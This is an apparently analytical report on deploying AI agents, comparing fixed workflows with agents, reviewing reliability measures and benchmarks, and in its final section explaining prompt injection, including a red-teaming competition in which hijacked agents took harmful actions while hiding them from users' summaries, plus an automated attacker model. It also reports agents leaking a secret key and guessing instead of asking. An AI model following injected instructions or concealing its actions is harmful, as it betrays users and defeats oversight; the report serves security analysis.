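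Supporters therefore attach many conditions to deployment. Telang and his co-authors want each agent to have its own identity, narrow permissions, full records of its actions, and someone inside the firm responsible for it. They also want people to make the decisions when the financial, legal or reputational stakes are high. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks for much the same in a blog post that New Business reprinted. It says an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

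The main remaining disagreement is about sensitive work that a person checks. Suppose the hospital's agent reads patients' records and drafts claims, and a clerk approves each claim before it goes out. The security agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule this out, while Telang and his co-authors would allow it under the right controls. The hospital should use the agent this way only if the clerk would catch most serious mistakes and the agent cannot send the records anywhere else.

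## The case for ordinary software and fixed workflows first

The hospital may not need an agent to draft its claims. An ordinary program could look up each patient's insurer, call a language model once to pick out the diagnosis and treatment from the doctor's notes, and fill in the form using fixed rules. Some engineers think both sides overlook this option, because critics compare using an agent with waiting, while supporters compare it with having employees do the work. An agent is a sound choice only if it also does better than the best program someone could write for the task.

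People can list the steps of many tasks in advance. A program that follows the list is more predictable than an agent, usually costs less to run, and gives an attacker fewer actions to hijack. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) would therefore keep agents for tasks whose steps can't be listed in advance. Dropping a low-value process, as the six security agencies suggest, can be better still. If a supplier sends the hospital forty small invoices a month, asking for one monthly statement might save more work than any software.

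### One invoice, three designs

Suppose the hospital group receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. For each one, somebody has to read the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, compare them with the order and the delivery record, and pay or query the invoice.

A program that uses only rules works well if suppliers type these details into a web form, because each figure arrives in a labelled box. It works badly on scanned paper from hundreds of suppliers with different layouts. Trooskens and colleagues tested several systems on 5,680 invoices with poorly scanned text. Fixed text patterns correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total. When a pattern finds nothing, the program can at least send the invoice to a clerk, so that kind of failure loses time rather than money.

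A workflow in which a model extracts the fields and ordinary code does everything else raised accuracy on key fields to 80.0% in the same test. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an invoice tracker of this kind, built on the automation platform n8n. Software turns the scan into text, and Claude picks out the fields. Fixed code then cleans up the format, checks for duplicates, compares the invoice with existing records, and sends some cases to a person.

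At 80% accuracy per field, only about a third of invoices with five key fields would have all five right if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in bad scans, so the real share may be higher. Code can catch a missing date or a total that doesn't match the order, but it may miss a plausible wrong figure when there is no order to check it against. A fraudster could also hide text in an invoice to make the model return a different bank account. However, the model can't pay anyone, and the code can refuse any account the hospital doesn't have on file for that supplier.

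An agent with email and payment access could do more. If a delivery arrived two boxes short, it could find the delivery note, write to the supplier, read the reply and pay the corrected amount. But a false email saying the supplier has changed banks might lead it to pay a thief. The agent might also reveal one supplier's prices to another, or pay the same invoice twice. Trooskens and colleagues gave none of their systems email or payment access, so their results don't show how often such mistakes would happen.

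Developers can make an agent safer, and more like a workflow, by moving some of these decisions back into fixed code. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes agents whose program pauses to ask the user for card details, checks the card number, stores it, and retrieves it when a payment needs it, so they don't rely on a model to copy out the details. The hospital could do the same with suppliers' bank accounts, so that the agent could choose which supplier to pay but not the account that receives the money.

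### What an auditor can check and what an invoice costs

If an auditor asks why the hospital paid an invoice, she can read the rules-only program and run it again. With the workflow, she can compare the extracted fields with the scan and then rerun the code. With the agent, she can read a log of every lookup, email and payment, but a second run might take different steps.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) compares the same three designs for repairing faults in Microsoft's cloud network. It puts reproducibility at about 50% for agents, 90% for workflows that call a model, and 100% for code alone. All three keep full logs, so an auditor can see what the agent did with one invoice but can't be confident that it would treat the next similar one the same way.

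Costs also vary more with an agent. In Malik's system, an agent run uses roughly 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. A workflow run uses 1,000 to 5,000, and code alone uses none. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the agent would cost 5 to 25 cents per invoice and the workflow 0.5 to 2.5 cents. A difficult invoice could cost much more with an agent because, as Microsoft explains, an agent may retry, accumulate text and start further agents. Workflows also vary. The one Trooskens and colleagues tested took a median of 2.7 seconds per invoice, but about a tenth of invoices needed retries and the slowest took 183 seconds.

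For the hospital, these differences are small. Saving 20 cents on each of 2,000 invoices would save $400 a month, and one wrong payment could cost more than that. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also found running costs negligible compared with the cost of expert labour. The saving matters more at very high volumes. For simple, structured requests, Trooskens and colleagues estimate that a million transactions a month would cost $555 using code that a model wrote once, compared with $22,000 if every transaction called a model. Several of these researchers work at XY.AI Labs, so independent tests would be useful.

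### What developers build

Pan and colleagues give good evidence of what developers choose in practice. They picked the 86 systems in their survey from 306 valid replies. They also held 20 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three researchers independently analysed the notes from each one.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. One team's system prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. The model has some freedom within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in an isolated environment with strict checks. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, most said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five.

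Only 39% of respondents had compared their systems with ordinary software or human work, and 83% of those who had preferred their agent. Given the results above, many of those "agents" were probably workflows with a model inside, so the preference fits the case for workflows quite well. Teams may have given agents more freedom since the study ended in late 2025.

The systems engineer Utkarsh Kanwat, who has built more than a dozen production systems, argues that long chains of steps are bound to fail. Jacobs's *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents* reports Kanwat's calculation that if each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it succeeds only 82% of the time. His own infrastructure agent takes three to five steps, each separately verifiable and reversible, with human confirmation along the way.

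Kanwat also found long conversations expensive because the model must process the whole exchange again at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the model processes 5,050 turns' worth over a 100-turn conversation. One such conversation cost between $50 and $100.

Kanwat's calculation of how errors compound, which he calls "mathematical reality", assumes that nobody corrects a mistake along the way. If checks caught and fixed four out of five errors, a 95% success rate per step would become 99%, and the agent would complete 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. The calculation also applies to a workflow that calls a model 20 times. It is a good argument against long chains of unchecked steps, but it doesn't show that long agent runs can't work.

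### Agents and workflows on the same tasks

In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a fixed workflow and an agent loop for each of 19 sets of test problems, including financial questions, medical calculations, scheduling and customer service. Both used the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and the agents 0.56. The workflows were also cheaper on all 19 sets, averaging $0.70 per 100 cases against $1.66 for the agents.

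The results varied widely by task. On questions about companies' financial reports, the workflow scored 0.75 and the agent 0.32. The agent did better on seven of the 19 tasks, though usually by a smaller margin. One was customer service for a simulated shop, where the agent scored 0.56 and the workflow 0.52. People would expect flexibility to help there, since customers can ask for almost anything.

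The comparison probably makes workflows look better than they are, because the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them by hand, while the agent received the same tools with a default prompt. Stronger models might also gain more from the freedom to choose their own steps. But carefully written prompts for a single model call also averaged 0.56, so on many of these problems the agent loop added cost without adding accuracy. Single calls did very badly on tasks that required tools, such as searching medical records.

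### Where fixed workflows break down

The main objection to fixed workflows is that they fail when the work doesn't follow the expected steps. *FlowScout* (2026) notes that they are hard to apply directly to open-ended tasks that require decisions along the way. This objection has grown stronger because models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person hours, and nobody could write out every step of those tasks beforehand. Workflows aren't always cheaper, either. The ones that *FlowScout* generates automatically cost at least 24% more to run than a standard agent loop, but they produce better results.

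Even routine work can contain rules that nobody has written down. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task where a model must build a system to screen supplier invoices. The model isn't given the rule for deciding which invoices to stop, and the examples leave out several kinds of fault, so it has to ask the customer. A developer at the hospital would face the same problem. If she never learned that one supplier bills for deposits separately, her workflow would keep making the same mistake until somebody noticed.

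Anthropic's advice has moved some way towards agents. In December 2024, it told developers to find the simplest solution, which for many applications meant improving a single model call, and to add complexity only when needed. Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) still recommends starting simple, but suggests trying one agent first and splitting the task into a workflow only if the agent can't do it reliably. The shift is only partial, because the newer guide mostly discusses workflows whose steps are carried out by agents.

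A single agent with a long prompt may be the simplest system to build, but its behaviour is harder to predict than a fixed program's. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* advises against using a single agent when the answer must be perfect on the first try, although the alternative it recommends is several agents, not ordinary code. A hospital paying invoices needs nearly that level of accuracy, because it may not get a wrong payment back.

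Workflows also need maintenance, such as when a supplier redesigns its invoices or a software update changes a file format. Agents can adapt to some of these changes without a developer's help, but they need maintenance of their own. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break an existing system, so some teams keep old models running alongside new ones.

Models can also reduce the work of building workflows. Kumar and colleagues had a strong coding model write and revise workflows for eight of their problem sets. The average score rose from 0.55 for the hand-built versions to between 0.62 and 0.76, depending on the method. For three of the eight, the coding model produced a program that needed no language model. Those were puzzles with tidy inputs, though, and real inputs such as a hospital's invoices would rarely be as tidy.

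Malik's system combines the two approaches. An agent investigates each new kind of network fault, and a human must approve any change it makes. After at least ten successful runs, 90% of them using the same sequence of actions, the system can turn the procedure into a workflow that calls a model only at certain steps. After 50 more successes and a human review, it can replace those steps with code. When an equipment update changed the output format and broke one of these programs, the system went back to using a model for that procedure until its new version had proved reliable.

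Over eight months, the share of incidents that code handled alone rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent's cost per incident fell by more than 70%. About a quarter of incidents still needed the agent. Malik describes his own employer's system and has no control group, so cheaper models or other changes may explain part of the fall in cost. The hospital could start with a fixed workflow for its invoices, let an agent investigate exceptions without being able to make payments, and add a rule whenever the same exception recurs.

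The case for workflows is much weaker for writing software, the largest current use of agents. Anthropic points out that a developer often can't predict which files a change will affect, and that automated tests can check much of the result. The workflow-first argument therefore rules out a larger share of agent uses if every kind of task counts equally than if tasks are weighted by how much people use agents for them today.

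## Whether agents are becoming reliable as well as capable

The engineer Kanwat calculates that an agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes only 36% of 20-step tasks, assuming that steps are independent and the agent never corrects a mistake. At 99.9% per step it would finish 98% of them, but real tasks can be far longer. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators. Over 318 steps, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% would raise the chance of finishing from 4% to 73%, so the agent would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

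Real agents can finish more tasks than this arithmetic suggests because they correct some of their errors. An agent that searches for flights on the wrong date may notice the date in the results and search again. Agents also finish more tasks when errors are concentrated in the hard ones. Suppose half of the hospital's billing tasks are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 90.1%. The average per step is still 95%, but the agent finishes 55% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, because it finishes nearly all the easy ones.

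Agents can also do worse on long tasks than their record on short ones suggests. The text the model reads grows with every step, and an early mistake can cause errors in every later step. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each of its first ten steps right but only a 95% chance for each of the next ten, it would finish 54% of 20-step tasks. Someone who had tested it only on ten-step tasks would have expected 82%.

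### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Researchers therefore run the agent several times on each task and also report pass@k, the share of tasks it completes in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k, the share it completes in all k. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass@5 is 99.999% and its pass^5 is 59%.

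Pass@k is useful when someone can easily pick the best of several attempts, as with code that has to pass tests. Pass^k is more useful for a billing agent, which usually gets one chance at each claim and has to handle similar claims correctly every day.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on tasks with simulated customers and proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. These results are more than two years old. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides the share of tasks completed every time by the average success rate. A result of 1 means the agent either always or never completes each task.

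Newer models do much better on some short tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 web-programming tasks in 63 runs. The model succeeded in 58 runs (92%) and completed 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, one task accounted for three of the five failures, and the model completed 18 or 19 tasks every time. Its pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, would then be 86% or 90%, compared with the 78% expected if failures were independent.

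Clustered failures are easier to manage than scattered ones, but only if a firm can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents' reliability has improved along with their average success. They divide reliability into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

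To measure consistency, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes it, and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task scores 0, and one that always or never succeeds scores 1. Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can get different scores. One that always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 1, while one with a 90% chance on every task scores 0.8², or 0.64.

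The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from Yao and colleagues. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

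Each model tried each task five times. The team then reworded each instruction in five ways, changed data formats, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the model rated its own confidence. A language model also read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Results stayed inconsistent from run to run. Models tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

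Newer models' stated confidence did match their actual success more closely, but that alone doesn't tell a clerk which claims to check. An agent that is 90% confident about every claim and right about 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which 10% are wrong. Newer models generally got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but they didn't improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest got worse.

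Newer models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is worrying for the billing office because its job is mostly to get amounts right.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of real work, and that they tested each benchmark with only one program around the model. They used a language model to judge rule-breaking. They also turned off the randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than these results suggest. With 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the average by almost four percentage points. Models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, might do better.

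Their consistency score is also 1 whether an agent always fails a task or always completes it. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it four times in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, although nearly every user would prefer the new version. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat even when failures fall sharply. For a firm deciding whether to use an agent, pass^k is probably more informative, because it counts only tasks that the agent gets right every time.

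Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from capability against the objection that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. They argue that the objection holds only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that current models are far from this on realistic tests. Until then, two equally accurate models can differ greatly in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that a firm can identify and avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

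The formula supports both the objection and the reply. The average of the squares can't be lower than the square of the average, so an agent with 99% average success must score at least 0.96 for consistency. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 60% it is 0.04. Capability therefore makes agents consistent on tasks they almost always complete, but it guarantees very little consistency on tasks they complete a little over half the time.

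### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different lengths. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. On its older set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, though it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

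The two models' 80% horizons differ by a factor of almost seven. Changes in the task set make the comparison rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress at the stricter 80% standard too. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a similar pattern in earlier models, with the 80% horizon doubling about every 204 days and the 50% horizon about every 207.

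METR's results don't contradict the finding that consistency has barely improved, because METR measures average success, while Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from it. If an agent's success rate on half-hour tasks rose from 80% to 95%, its users would see a quarter as many failures, but its consistency score might not change if it had failed on the same tasks each time. Users may not notice the improvement if they respond by assigning longer tasks. A firm that moved from 27-minute tasks with Opus 4.5 to three-hour tasks with Mythos Preview would still see about one failure in five, and each failure would waste more work.

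An 80% horizon also doesn't measure how reliably an agent can repeat a success on the same task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how long a task can be before an agent's chance of completing it in all four of four runs falls to 50%. On average across models, this four-run horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary single-run horizon.

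That is a smaller drop than independent failures would cause. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent would need about 84% success per run to have an even chance of four successes in a row. The four-run horizon would then be shorter than the 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in METR's first paper. Failures in METR's data therefore seem to be concentrated in certain tasks, as they were in the web-programming test. In another analysis that Zhao cites, repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

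### The constant-hazard model

If agents' success rates fell with task length in a simple way, firms could use the 50% horizon to calculate how long a task could be for an agent to complete it 99% of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, for each minute the task would take a person. A constant hazard gives the agent a half-life. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

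If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t = T × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 T, so the model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

METR's measurements don't fit this model well. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 1 hour 33 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times what METR measured. For Mythos Preview, it predicts more than five hours, but METR measured just over three. The earlier AI models METR tested also had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the model predicts about three times shorter.

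Ord has since abandoned the model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts another researcher's analysis, which adds a parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower k means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.37 for humans and around 0.6 for AI agents, and the agents' figure changed little as AI models improved. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. This is closer to METR's data, although the ratio for Opus 4.5 was only 0.09, which puzzled Ord.

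A falling hazard would mean that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts but worse on short ones, which would be a problem for a firm that wants near-perfect performance on short tasks. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes. With k at 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks that take less than a minute. METR's own type of curve gives another answer, and Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR didn't estimate even a 95% horizon in its first paper because it had too few tasks. The billing office therefore can't use an agent's headline time horizon to calculate how often it will fail on a five-minute claim.

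It also isn't clear that the hazard falls during a task. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a one-hour half-life on half of all tasks and a 16-hour half-life on the other half. It would fail about 27% of one-hour tasks. Yet lengthening tasks from four hours to five would cut successes by only about 7%, because nearly all the successes on tasks that long come from the easier half.

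Repeated runs can help separate these explanations, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao applied this method to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The older data contained some evidence that, for five leading models, the hazard rises as a task goes on. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The preprint has one author, who acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing, so other researchers should check it before anyone relies on it.

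If an agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on, a firm should split long jobs into short ones and check the work in between. If the risk of failure varies mostly from one task to another, it should focus on finding out which tasks the agent does well.

### How agents fail

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, bring together 27 papers and sort the failures into six groups:

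- errors in choosing a tool or filling in its fields
- plans that break a stated constraint
- worse performance in long tasks as text accumulates
- poor coordination between several agents
- unsafe behaviour, either under attack or when instructions are incomplete
- faults in the tests themselves

They find that failures grow faster than task length alone would suggest, and that agents that do well on the parts of a task don't reliably complete the whole. Adding software around the model, such as planners or checkers, doesn't consistently help. They also report substantial progress on single tool calls, short web tasks and narrow coding problems.

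*OSWorld 2.0* shows several of these failures together. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit a travel expense claim by reading the expense policy, matching emailed receipts to bank charges, and finding an employee number in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. It should also notice an inconsistency in the evidence and ask the user about it.

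The agents usually handled individual clicks and commands well. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't verify the result. They could act on feedback but rarely looked for it, and they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. This matters because the most hopeful response to the problem of compounding errors is that agents can fix their own mistakes.

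Some agents also did harm while completing their tasks. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site without noticing that its files contained a secret key. A test that checks only whether the project was uploaded would count that run as a success.

### Late-2026 results on realistic work

In June 2026, the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available points. The same model scored 83.5% on the earlier version of the test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. For most of the models that the researchers compared by task length, completion fell sharply as tasks got longer and reached zero on tasks over 163 minutes. Each attempt cost about $72 in model fees, or around $350 per completed task, not counting the cost of checking which attempts had succeeded.

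These results aged quickly. By late November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a results page from a company that funds and builds AI tests, listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% on the same 108 tasks. If that figure is comparable, the best completion rate had more than doubled in about five months. The page also lists leading scores on other tests of professional work:

| Work | Test | Best model listed | Success rate |
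|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering by typed commands | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Professional tasks in 55 sub-industries | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% |
| Long tasks on a desktop computer | *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% |
| Insurance underwriting | SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Grok 4.7 | 30.5% |
| Financial analysis and compliance | SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Grok 4.6 | 25.1% |
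| Revenue operations | SnorkelRevOps | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.4% |

These scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary office work. Test designers tend to choose tasks that current models often fail, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. An agent that completes a quarter of difficult finance problems might correctly process nearly all routine invoices. But the results show that agents that do well at coding don't necessarily do well at finance or insurance.

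Freelance work is harder still. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects that clients paid professionals to do. The test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Scale Labs, which helped develop the test, reports that three people evaluate each result and the majority decides whether it meets the professional's standard.

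When the test launched in 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the rise may come from the stronger software around the newer agents and from a second agent that criticised their work. The testers found that this critic improved results.

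Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time, the cost per acceptable project would be about $950, more than the average price of hiring a freelancer. The real cost may be lower, since the testers set the cap so that most projects wouldn't reach it.

Checking the work was difficult too. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it overstated success on newer ones by a factor of two to three. Firms that use one model to grade another should therefore compare the grader's verdicts with a person's each time they change models.

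Agents did no worse on the projects that take humans longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's horizons may therefore be a good guide to software work but a poor one to other work. Results differ widely even among tasks done at a computer. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and less than two months later Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on tasks lasting about 1.6 hours.

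Even good scores on such tests could overstate what agents can do at work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of these tests, including the freelance one, for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores improve, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A hospital billing clerk, by contrast, often has to work out what the task is and whom to ask about it.

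### What this means for the dispute

Critics are right that agents often fail on long, realistic tasks outside coding, and that an agent's confidence is a poor guide to which open-ended tasks it got wrong. But as supporters say, the best agents' failure rates on any fixed set of tasks have been falling quickly, so a failure rate from early 2026 is weak evidence about an agent released late that year.

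Agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so their failures are less random than critics suggest. A firm can therefore learn something about an agent by running it several times on the firm's own work. In a trial, the hospital could group last year's claims by type, run the agent on each claim five times with slightly different wording, and see which types it gets right every time.

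If the agent handles a single claim correctly five times out of five, its true success rate on that claim could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. The hospital would need to test the agent on many claims of each type before trusting it with any of them unattended, and repeat the test whenever the model changed. If a clerk checks every claim anyway, a much shorter trial could show whether the agent saves time.

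## Whether agents can resist hostile instructions in what they read

The hospital would learn little about prompt injection by testing the billing agent on last year's claims, because hardly anyone would have written those claims to mislead an agent. The best models now resist most prompt injections. Whether that is good enough for the hospital depends on how many attempts attackers get and how much harm one successful attack would do.

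### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

When a clerk asks the agent to summarise emails from insurers, the model receives the emails, her request and the developer's instructions as one long sequence of tokens. It predicts each next token from the whole sequence, so an instruction inside an email goes through the same calculation as the clerk's request. Developers can label the email as outside material and train the model to prioritise the clerk's request, which makes the model much less likely to obey instructions in the email. But this priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the program enforces it.

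Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language most databases use for commands. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. On the hospital's payment page, someone could type a fragment of a command instead of an invoice number, and the database might return every patient's bill. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command, with a blank for the invoice number, separately from the visitor's text. The command is already fixed by the time the text is used, so the database only looks for an invoice whose number matches the text, and finds none.

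Language models have no equivalent of that blank. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security staff not to treat the two problems alike. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C: "it's very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated". In the post that compared prompt injection with scams, OpenAI said much the same that month about the agent in its Atlas browser.

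The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program that acts with someone else's authority. The sender of a hostile email can't pay a refund from the hospital's account, but the agent can, so the sender tries to make the agent do it. The NCSC recommends marking outside text as data because this makes attacks harder, but it expects some risk to remain whatever product a firm buys. It says that a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

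Without an enforced boundary, nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore a hostile email, but that doesn't determine how often it will obey one. If it did so once in a billion emails, the hospital could ignore the problem, so the dispute depends on measured rates.

### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack AI agents, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and government AI institutes from the UK and the US. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controls one piece of text that the agent will read, such as an email,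 a file or part of a web page.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent emails marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. A user who read only the summary would miss the deadline and have no reason to suspect an attack. The agent's log would show what happened, but the researchers think such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

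Every model failed sometimes. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of difficult science questions, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. The researchers think resistance to these attacks depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are, so the hospital can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

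Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One participant's family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who can beat Opus 4.5 can therefore beat most of the other models with little extra work.

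Attackers succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against coding agents, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer, and 4.8% against agents that use tools such as email and online shops. Coding is the largest current use of agents, so weighting tasks by use makes the results slightly more favourable to agents. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more than the other scenarios did, which would make the result less informative about coding agents in general.

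Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single exchange, because participants knew much more than most attackers would. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger and which tools the agent had already used. Someone attacking the hospital would have to guess what the clerk had asked for, what the agent could do, and perhaps the number of a particular claim.

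The 0.5% success rate is an upper bound only with respect to what attackers know, and more skilled or persistent attackers could still push it higher. It is an average over every attempt, including those by beginners and abandoned drafts. Participants submitted about a quarter of all attempts for judging, and 13% of those succeeded. Each attack had to work in one exchange, so the competition didn't test attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

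Automated attackers can also do much better than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. On OpenAI's copy of the competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but a well-funded criminal group or a government might be able to train a similar model.

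### How repeated attempts change a small rate

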